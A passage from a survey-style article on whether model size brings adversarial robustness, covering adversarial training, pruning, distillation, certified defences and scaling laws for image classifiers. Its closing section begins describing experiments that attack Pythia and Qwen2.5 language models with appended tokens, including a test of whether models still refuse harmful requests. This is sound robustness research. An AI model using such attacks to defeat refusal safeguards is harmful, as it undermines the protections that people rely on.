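| 186 million | None | Basic | 52.9% |
| 186 million | None | Improved | 56.9% |
| 267 million | None | Improved | 57.2% |
| 36 million | 500,000 | Basic | 58.4% |
| 36 million | 500,000 | Improved | 62.8% |
| 267 million | 500,000 | Improved | 65.9% |

Size helps in every comparison where the recipe and the data stay the same. But using five times as many parameters added 2.1 points with the basic recipe, while the extra images added 7.6 points for the smallest network. With the extra images and the improved recipe, the smallest network also beat one seven times its size that was trained on only the original data.

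More images helped only if they resembled the test images. When Gowal and colleagues went from 500,000 extra images to a million, they had to include less relevant ones, and robust accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.9%. Network shape also mattered, with a 46-layer network beating a wider 28-layer one by 0.7 to 1.0 points for about the same training time.

One of their results shows that weak tests can overstate a large network's robustness. A network with 267 million parameters, trained with a different objective, appeared to have 71.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, but a stronger set of attacks reduced this to 60.6%. The 10.5-point difference is larger than any gain from size in the table.

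### Robust overfitting

The point at which training stops can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because robust test error can rise late in training. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, for example, robust test error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues did about as well as the best result reported for TRADES, so much of the apparent progress from newer training methods had come from stopping at a good moment. Other standard remedies, such as penalising large weights or blending training images together, did no better than early stopping.

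Wu and colleagues traced the problem mainly to stability, which declines during training while ordinary accuracy holds up. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a deeper cause. An attacked image keeps the label of the original, even though the attack may have made it a less clear example of its class. Training the network to be fully confident in that label then acts like label noise, which the network eventually memorises. On this account, robust test error would rise during training and later fall, and robust overfitting is the early part of that curve. Better labels for the attacked images should reduce the problem.

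The evidence is mixed on whether larger networks, which can memorise more, suffer worse robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that changing network size did not prevent it. They also observed double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, then rises, then falls again for the largest ones.

This pattern depends on the activation function. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained 28-layer networks of increasing width and measured their error at the end of training (*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*). Networks with ReLU showed double descent. With SiLU, a smooth function that bends more gently, the error fell steadily as width increased. A SiLU network of width 4 matched the error of a ReLU network of width 15, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. At the largest widths, the two activations gave about the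 same error.

SiLU seems to work by limiting how closely the network fits attacked training images. In an 18-layer network, robust training accuracy at the end of training was 82% with ReLU and 56% with SiLU, but robust test accuracy was 49% with both. With early stopping, robust test accuracy was slightly higher with ReLU, at 51.1% against 49.4%. So the middle range in which size hurts appears in ReLU networks that train for too long, and we can infer little from it about what a network of that size can achieve.

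When training stops can affect robustness more than network size does. The CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues lost about 8 points of robust accuracy as training continued past its peak, roughly four times the difference between the narrow and wide networks of Mądry and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate set of images to choose when to stop training each network.

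### The record so far and the ImageNet prediction

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its default test. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues raised the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with extra data from 59.5% to 65.9%, for perturbations of up to 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. Larger networks, more data and better training recipes all contributed to this progress, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

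Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model reached about 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, about 11 points above the previous record.

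Bubeck and Sellke speculated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. If 71% counts as robust, these results contradict that prediction, because a network with a tenth of the lower number was enough. But no billion-parameter model has yet achieved accuracy under attack close to what people expect on unaltered photographs, so the prediction could still be right by that stricter standard.

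It is also unclear which dataset the prediction should use. Bubeck and Sellke counted the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection, but most experiments use the version with a thousand classes, which has about 1.2 million training images. With the same guess about dimension, the predicted requirement for that version is only about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ parameters, and the vision transformer falls at the lower end of this range. If we count the billion web images instead, the requirement rises to at least 10¹², but the law probably doesn't apply there, since a network with fewer parameters than training images is unlikely to fit them below the noise level.

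Training a classifier with 10¹⁰ parameters would not settle whether scale is necessary or sufficient for robustness. If the classifier were very robust, this would show that such a size can be enough when combined with suitable data and training. It would not show that the size was necessary, because a better training method might get the same result from a smaller network, as happened repeatedly on CIFAR-10. If the classifier were not robust, the cause could be too little data or a poor training method.

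## Compressed networks, sparse networks and certified defences

Refuting claim (a), that no small model can be robust, requires a small network that stays accurate under attack. One way to look for such a network is to train a large robust one and shrink it.

### Pruning

Ye, Xu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019). Ordinary training gave their smallest network 98.25% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training from scratch gave it 11.35% on both measures. That is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network presumably classified every digit as a one, the same kind of failure that Mądry and colleagues saw.

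Ye and colleagues then adversarially trained a network four times as wide and pruned it during training. Their method keeps two copies of the weights, and a penalty keeps the two close. The first copy is trained on attacked images, and the second is the nearest copy to it with enough filters set to zero. The pruned network was as small as the one that had failed, but it had 96.22% ordinary accuracy and 89.41% robust accuracy.

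So the small network could represent a robust classifier, and the extra width was needed only to find it. A small network trained from scratch with initial weights copied from the large one still didn't become both accurate and robust, so better starting values were not the reason.

Pruning lowers robust accuracy more on harder images. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. It adjusts the scores to lower the loss on attacked images, using only the top-scoring weights at each step. Then it deletes the other weights and adversarially trains those that remain. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network with 15.3 million weights, trained with 500,000 extra images.

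| Weights removed | Weights left | Pruned after training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 million | – | 51.9% |
| 90% | 1.5 million | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| 95% | 770,000 | 48.7% | 42.3% |
| 99% | 153,000 | 41.7% | 24.6% |

At the smallest size, a network trained from scratch scores 27.3 points below the full network, and pruning recovers 17.1 of those points. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of training a small network from scratch. The other 10.2 points may reflect a limit on what 153,000 weights can represent, or the search may have missed a better network. The result also holds under AutoAttack, a strong attack, where the full network scored 48.3% and the one with 95% of its weights removed scored 44.8%.

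A 28-layer network kept 47.3% robust accuracy with about 61,000 of its 6.1 million weights. That is slightly above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which was far larger but was trained without extra images and with an older recipe. Recording which connections survive takes only about 8 bits per remaining weight, so the pruned network still stores far less information than the full one. The law of robustness probably doesn't apply here, because a network with 61,000 weights is unlikely to fit 550,000 images below the noise level.

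Results on ImageNet are less encouraging. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 95% of a network's 25.5 million weights, its robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 fell from 32.0% to 21.4%. Removing 99% reduced it to 13.0%.

They also pruned a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained without attacked images and had 95% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They deleted half its weights, using scores trained on attacked images, and left the rest unchanged. This raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. The full network was much less robust than a smaller one contained within it, which counts against claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures. However, choosing which weights to delete was itself a form of adversarial training.

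Compression may not need to start from a robust network either. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that networks compressed before adversarial training can be about as robust as other adversarially trained models. It is harder to tell which pruning method works best, though claim (a) requires only that one works. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found the methods so intricate that they were hard to compare fairly, and built a common benchmark for them.

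### Distillation

Distillation, in which a small student network imitates a teacher, doesn't get around the law of robustness, but it could still lower the student's robust test error, which the law doesn't cover.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, attack the student's images during training and teach it to give the same class probabilities that the teacher gives on the unaltered images. Their student has 2.3 million parameters. These are its robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack:

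| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | – | 46.9% |
| 46.2 million parameters | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| 11.2 million parameters | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| 2.3 million parameters | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| 11.2 million parameters, ordinary training | 0% | 44.6% |

The student trained with the largest teacher has 5% as many parameters as that teacher and is 6.2 points less robust. It is 3.5 points more robust than the same network trained without a teacher, so adversarial training alone did not reach the highest robustness possible with 2.3 million parameters.

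The size of the teacher seems to matter little. The teacher with 11.2 million parameters was 12 points less robust than the largest one, yet produced an almost equally robust student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled that network into a copy of itself, robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 51.2%. A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities are less confident than the original labels. This would fit the argument in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that full confidence in the labels of attacked images acts like noise.

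Students trained only on unaltered images did worse. The student of the teacher with 11.2 million parameters reached 38.2% robust accuracy, and the student of the largest and most robust teacher reached only 21.7%. So training a small network to copy a large one's outputs on unaltered images doesn't reliably make it robust.

### Many parameters, few of them in use

Mixture-of-experts networks contain many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each input to only one or two of them. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters with almost no extra computation per input. The law of robustness depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of computation, so in principle extra experts could allow a smoother fit.

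*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with linear experts. Suppose the data form E groups that lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each group has its own expert. A single linear model has to fit all the groups at once, so its coefficient vector is the sum of the experts' vectors. If the experts' vectors all have the same length, their sum is √E times as long. A linear model's Lipschitz constant is the length of its coefficient vector, so with 32 experts, each expert's constant is 5.7 times smaller than the single model's. The law's lower bound falls by the same factor, since the mixture has E times as many parameters.

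This result needs favourable data. If two experts receive groups that are mirror images of each other with the same labels, the best single model is flat and each expert is steeper. The proof also fixes the routing in advance, but a real attacker can push an input towards a different expert. For a router that blends two experts smoothly, the slope at a point where both have equal weight includes an extra term of up to

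$$\tfrac14\,|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\cdot\|s_1-s_2\|$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the router's weight vectors for them. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the router's vectors are 10 apart, this adds 5 to the slope. If the experts agree, it adds nothing.

Puigcerver and colleagues compared the robustness of an ordinary vision transformer with that of a mixture of experts, which had 32 experts in every second feedforward layer and used two of them for each image patch. They trained both on 300 million images and then on ImageNet. The ordinary network used 8.9 billion operations per image and the mixture used 12.4 billion. The mixture made fewer errors under 40-step attacks over a wide range of limits on perturbation size, with and without adversarial training. An ordinary network needed 17.9 billion operations per image to roughly match it.

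The advantage may come mostly from better classification, since the mixture already made fewer errors on unaltered ImageNet images (17.8% against 19.3%). On the 300-million-image dataset, robustness improved with up to 16 experts but not beyond. On ImageNet, every mixture with more than two experts did about equally well. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that adding experts is an effective way to improve robustness, but their ImageNet results support this only for the first few.

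Attacks often changed which experts the router chose, affecting up to about half of the selections in one layer, but they did not remove the mixture's advantage. Experts that compete for the same input therefore probably give similar outputs. This similarity protects against attacks on the router but makes many of the extra parameters redundant.

### Randomized smoothing

Size might pay off more with a defence other than adversarial training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into one with a provable guarantee:

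1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image.
2. Classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise many times and output the most common answer.

Suppose the classifier gives its most common answer with probability p_A and its second most common with probability p_B. Then no change to the image shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

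can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, 90% of the votes for "horse" and 10% for "deer", Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof considers the most fragile classifier that labels 90% of noisy copies "horse". Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attack, and 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the image, so an attack has to move the image at least that far to tie the vote. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from many noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

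If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.64 allows an attacker to change about 400 numbers in an image by 8/255 each. An ImageNet image usually has about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.4/255. These guarantees are therefore much weaker than protection against attacks within the usual pixel limits.

The theorem holds for classifiers of any size or design. Size matters only if it makes the classifier more accurate on noisy images. In practice, useful guarantees usually require a classifier trained to cope with noise, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out.

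*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided special training by cleaning up the noisy copies first. The cleaning was done by a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, with 552 million parameters. A standard ImageNet classifier with 305 million parameters then labelled the cleaned images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as a given value. At radius 0.5 it was 71.1%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues and 57% for the best previous result.

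This is a large gain from two models that nobody had trained for robustness. It doesn't support claim (b), because the smoothing procedure is a defence, and ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attacks of this length. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds details that belong to the wrong class.

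Their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that the classifier's size was not the main cause of the gain. With the same denoiser, a classifier with 87 million parameters reached 63.0% at radius 0.5, and one with 36 million reached 55.7%. But the larger classifier had also trained on more images. After brief further training on denoised images, the smaller one reached 63.8%. When both had this extra training, the larger classifier was 1.7 points ahead at radius 0.5 and 0.9 points behind at radius 1.

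The denoiser's training also mattered. On images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of noise levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that choosing the noise level for each input also helps, without changing the classifier. These experiments did not vary the denoiser's size on its own, so the effect of its size is unknown.

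Smoothing also takes a lot of compute at test time. Carlini and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to certify it, which takes about two minutes per image on one processor at their reported speed.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A known Lipschitz constant L also guarantees that small enough changes to an image can't alter the network's answer, and checking this takes only one pass per image. For several classes, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the guaranteed radius as the gap between the top two class scores divided by √2·L.

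The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the constant of the whole network, so 30 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a billion. Designers therefore usually keep every layer's constant at 1. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, do this without shrinking the signal. *LiST* (2026) notes that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

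Until recently these networks were small, and their gains from size soon levelled off. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion parameters. They update the orthogonal matrices directly, with cheap approximations that keep them orthogonal, and replace image filters with operations that shift parts of the signal to neighbouring positions. On 400 ImageNet classes, with the depth fixed at 32 layers, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily with width:

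| Parameters (approximate) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling adds a little under two points, with no sign yet of levelling off. However, the share of correctly classified images that are also certified rises only from 57% to 58%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in adversarially trained networks, where extra width helped mainly by improving ordinary accuracy. Depth alone stopped helping at around 64 layers.

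On all thousand classes, increasing the parameter count from one to two billion raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 0.14. An earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7% at the smaller radius using synthetic images, so extra data made up for most of a twentyfold difference in size.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network without adding data could reduce certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Adding synthetic images raised accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%, and doubling the network again after that added only 0.9 points.

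Even at two billion parameters, these networks certify far fewer ImageNet images at radius 1 than the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues, which reached 54.3% with fewer than half as many parameters. But that classifier used models pretrained on more data, and its guarantee is probabilistic and requires thousands of passes per image.

Language models are harder to constrain, partly because attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different words, has no simple Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A model that matched the baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee, although its true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller.

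## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

Claim (c), that a large model is robust once adversarially trained, is partly about networks that nobody has built. Researchers estimate how such networks would perform using a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size, data and compute. They fit this formula to the results of many smaller training runs.

### Fitting and extrapolating

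To fit a scaling law, researchers train networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and measure each network's test loss. They choose a formula with a few unknown constants and find the values that bring its predictions closest to the measurements. The formula usually contains power-law terms such as A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. If α is 0.24, making the network ten times as large divides this term by 10^0.24, or about 1.7.

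Extrapolation assumes that the formula still holds far outside the measured range, with the same kind of network, training recipe and attack. The result also depends on the formula's shape. The straight line that Zimmerli and colleagues fitted to untargeted distortions eventually reaches an attack success rate of zero, but only because it has no floor, whereas a formula with a constant floor levels off. Both shapes may fit about equally well over the range that researchers can feasibly measure.

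### A formula for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues based their scaling laws on 238 training runs. They used eight WideResNets (convolutional networks with unusually wide layers) with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they trained on synthetic ones from image generators. They made seven sets of graded quality, partly by running one generator for fewer refinement steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A score of 0 means the statistics match, and the seven sets scored between 35.5 and 1.65. They used almost every image only once in training, so the dataset size D counts distinct images.

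The main formula for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

with A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two quantities depend on data quality:

$$B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The loss combines performance on attacked and unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's main constants to 40 runs on the best image set and the two quality exponents to three other sets. It then accurately predicted the losses on two further sets. The formula fitted poorly when they included the worst set, so they also developed a more complicated version.

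If only N grows, the first term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about 18 times as many parameters. The second term stays the same because it depends on the number of images. The third is a floor that neither more parameters nor more images can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and reduce B', so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. With this conversion, the formula gives the following robust accuracies under a 40-step attack:

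| Training images | 316 million parameters | 3.16 billion | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, FID 1.65 | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| 100 million, FID 1.65 | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| Unlimited, FID 1.65 | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| Unlimited, FID 0 | 85% | 87% | 90% |

Even an infinitely large network trained on 5 million images would stay below the 71% that a network with 316 million parameters reaches with 100 million images. So under this formula, claim (c) fails if only the network's size grows.

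The formula also implies that a network with 6 million parameters could reach at most about 72%, even with unlimited images of the best available quality. Small networks did worse than predicted on the larger datasets, and Bartoldson and colleagues left those runs out of the fit. This is some evidence for claim (a), that no small model can be robust, though it concerns only what this training recipe achieves, not what small networks can represent.

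### Dividing a compute budget

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of images, D, so with fixed compute a larger network must train on fewer images. Minimising the formula under this constraint gives an optimal N that grows as compute^0.48 and an optimal D that grows as compute^0.52. With a hundred times the compute, the optimum has about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. When the images are poor, the optimum shifts towards larger networks. For the worst image set, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same increase in compute would call for about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many images.

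By this standard, the earlier record model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training compute. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the earlier model. The earlier model's extra parameters used compute that would have improved robustness more if it had gone toward training on more images. The result doesn't show that the extra parameters themselves made the model less robust. Small departures from the optimal size also matter little, since even a network half that size can reach the same loss with about 10% more compute.

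Their most robust network had 366 million parameters and was trained on a mix of real images and 500 million synthetic ones, 300 million of them distinct. It reached the 74% mentioned earlier. The formula predicts about the same figure, which suggests that it can be extrapolated modestly, although the real images and the stronger attack make the comparison inexact.

### The predicted plateau

The plateau of 90% is much more speculative. It assumes synthetic images with an FID of 0, which no generator in the experiments achieved. With the best real generator, the formula levels off at about 84%. The loss floor for perfect data, 0.48, is also far below any measured loss. The formula gives a loss of 0.73 for the largest network and dataset used in the fit.

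The experiments clearly show diminishing returns, but other formulas fitted to them give different answers about where those returns end. The more complicated version has a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect data, which corresponds to about 87% robust accuracy. The simpler method fits a power law to the lowest loss at each compute budget, without a floor, so it can't predict a plateau. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, with images of FID 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which corresponds to 88% robust accuracy, while the two formulas with a floor predict about 80%.

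Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Split optimally, that compute would train a model with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images. The estimate is very sensitive to the accuracy target because human performance is close to the plateau. With perfect data, the formula gives 86% at 10²⁵ FLOPs and 89% at 10³⁰, so the last three percentage points require 100,000 times as much compute. Large language models are already trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, so if the formula is right, the obstacle to reaching 86% would be the data.

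### What people see in the attacked images

To test whether people would do better than their best network, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, tried to classify them. The three people classified about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 44%. If people also classified all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

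An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most participants made the same mistake, for example because a horse now looked like a dog. The rest did not clearly show anything.

Attacks within the 8/255 limit seem to change what people see in some images when the attacked network is itself fairly robust, although such attacks are usually assumed not to. This may happen because the attack then has to alter features that people use too. The benchmark's label is still "horse" for a picture that now shows a dog, so a network that classified every image as people do would lose points. If so, the plateau is due more to a fault in the test than to a weakness of networks, and we should compare 74% with about 90% instead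 of 100%, which still leaves a gap of nearly 17 points.

The human figure is rough because it comes from only three people, all from one research group, who knew the images had been attacked. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues defined invalid images as ones that people mostly got wrong. Removing these images raised estimated human accuracy to 96.5% and the network's to 79.5%, but the human score had to rise under that definition.

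The comparison is also uneven because the attack targeted the network, not the people. An attack designed to fool people might lower their score further. Human accuracy isn't a mathematical limit for networks either. Li and colleagues' argument about well-separated classes implies that a classifier could in principle still answer "horse" when people see a dog. The 90.5% figure may therefore be close to the predicted plateau only by coincidence, especially since the plateau shifts by several points depending on the formula.

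A network near the human score would not necessarily classify images the way people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and measured how many directions these images vary in. The images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust networks. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust, but most looked like noise even for robust networks.

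The comparison with photographs exaggerates the difference, because people also recognise a cat in many images no camera would produce, such as a photograph with added noise, though they wouldn't confidently call pure noise a cat. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness requires much lower dimensions, but a correlation across 18 networks can't show which one causes the other.

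### An earlier fit with less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already reached a pessimistic conclusion about compute. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets of 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They varied the loss function, the activation, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 bins by training compute, took the best robust accuracy in each bin and fitted

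$$\text{accuracy}=C\cdot(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of about 2.4 points for the same increase at the scale of their record model, if the compute is divided well between model size and data. Differences in study design probably explain much of this gap. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so extra compute went into larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks.

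The two studies agree that compute alone is an inefficient way to gain robustness and that more data makes compute more effective. Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with compute when they added synthetic images, and that model size then mattered more. The two studies disagree about the limit of robustness, since a power law in accuracy has no plateau and eventually exceeds 100%. The power-law fit covers only a hundredfold range of compute, so it can't resolve this disagreement.

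Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier result. They checked the code and settings carefully, but their network reached a robust accuracy of only 59.9%, compared with the reported 63.6%. By their formula, closing that gap by adding compute would take hundreds of times as much. Small details of the training setup can therefore matter more than any increase in scale they tested.

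### Why the data must grow

Robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification, however large the network. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of points in d dimensions. Each point is the centre of its class, θ or −θ, plus Gaussian noise.

Suppose d is 10,000, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each entry has a typical size of 5. A learner who has seen one example x with label y can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input x′ from the class with centre θ, the score w·x′ is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 entries.

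An attacker can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling by moving every entry of the input by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. The weights have an average magnitude of about 4, so the score falls by about 10,200 and the classifier does no better than guessing. If the learner averages ten examples, the weights contain less noise and their average magnitude is about 1.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only 3,800, and the classifier withstands it.

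In general, robustness to a change of ε per entry requires ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, even when one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. With fewer examples, the error under attack is close to 50%. The proof covers every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so extra parameters can't replace the missing examples. This rules out claim (c) for such data if the training set is fixed.

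The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the distribution, however. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to 1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes small changes. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is easier to achieve there. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Since the network had enough capacity to fit the training set, its low test accuracy was more likely due to a lack of data than a lack of parameters.

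The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. They use the fact that measuring accuracy requires correct labels, but measuring stability under perturbation does not.

Image generators can supply almost unlimited training images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 85 million parameters on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.9% with only real images to 71.3% when half the images were generated and 73.8% when 90% were.

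Earlier results they collected also show that image quality matters. A WideResNet with 36 million parameters reached 63.4% when trained with 100 million images from an older generator and 67.3% with 20 million from a better one. The second result also beat the 64.2% reached by a network seven times as large trained with only a million generated images, though the training recipes differed.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for simple distributions, more training data can widen the gap between robust and standard models in accuracy on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can even reduce robust models' accuracy on these inputs. Both results concern accuracy without an attack, so they don't contradict the gains in robust accuracy.

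### The forecasts since 2024

The prediction of slow progress has held so far. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, less than two points above the 2024 record. This is weak evidence for the forecast, since the listed models date from 2024 or earlier. Progress could also have slowed because fewer people were working on the problem. The best result is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau, so it can't show whether the plateau exists.

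The small gains since the forecast did not come mainly from scale. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) obtained the 75.28% by modifying the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training. Before each activation function, they replaced values close to their average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. By the scaling formula, the same gain would otherwise take about four times the training compute. However, the operation has zero gradient near the average, which can hinder gradient-based attacks, so an attack designed for this defence might find more failures than AutoAttack did.

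The vision transformers of Wu and colleagues provide a better test of the formula. Increasing their size from 85 to 302 million parameters raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.2%, while training the smaller model three times as long raised it to 72.5%. The larger model, trained five times as long, reached 75.0%. The formula, which was fitted to WideResNets, predicts about 73% for that size and amount of training, even counting every repeated image as new. So a different architecture can beat the formula, as Bartoldson and colleagues expected when they called for better architectures and training algorithms.

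The constants are therefore specific to one family of networks and one training recipe, and they may not apply to other kinds of data. For text classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the share of pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness falls as models grow.

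## Controlled experiments on language models of different sizes

Some developers release families of language models that differ in little except size, which makes controlled comparisons easier than for most image classifiers. Howe and colleagues attacked models from two such families. The Pythia models they used range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a 1,500-fold difference, and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models they used range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are less uniform, because the smallest was probably trained on more text than the others.

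### Tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers by training them further on up to 20,000 examples per task. Four tasks were to identify spam, classify IMDB film reviews, decide whether two passwords match, and decide which of two words is longer. Two more were to decide which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful and which is more harmless. Every model got more than 85% right on the first four tasks, but none reached 75% on the last two. A seventh task tested whether the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which their developer had trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests, would refuse such requests.

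All three attacks add tokens at the end of the input and leave the rest unchanged.

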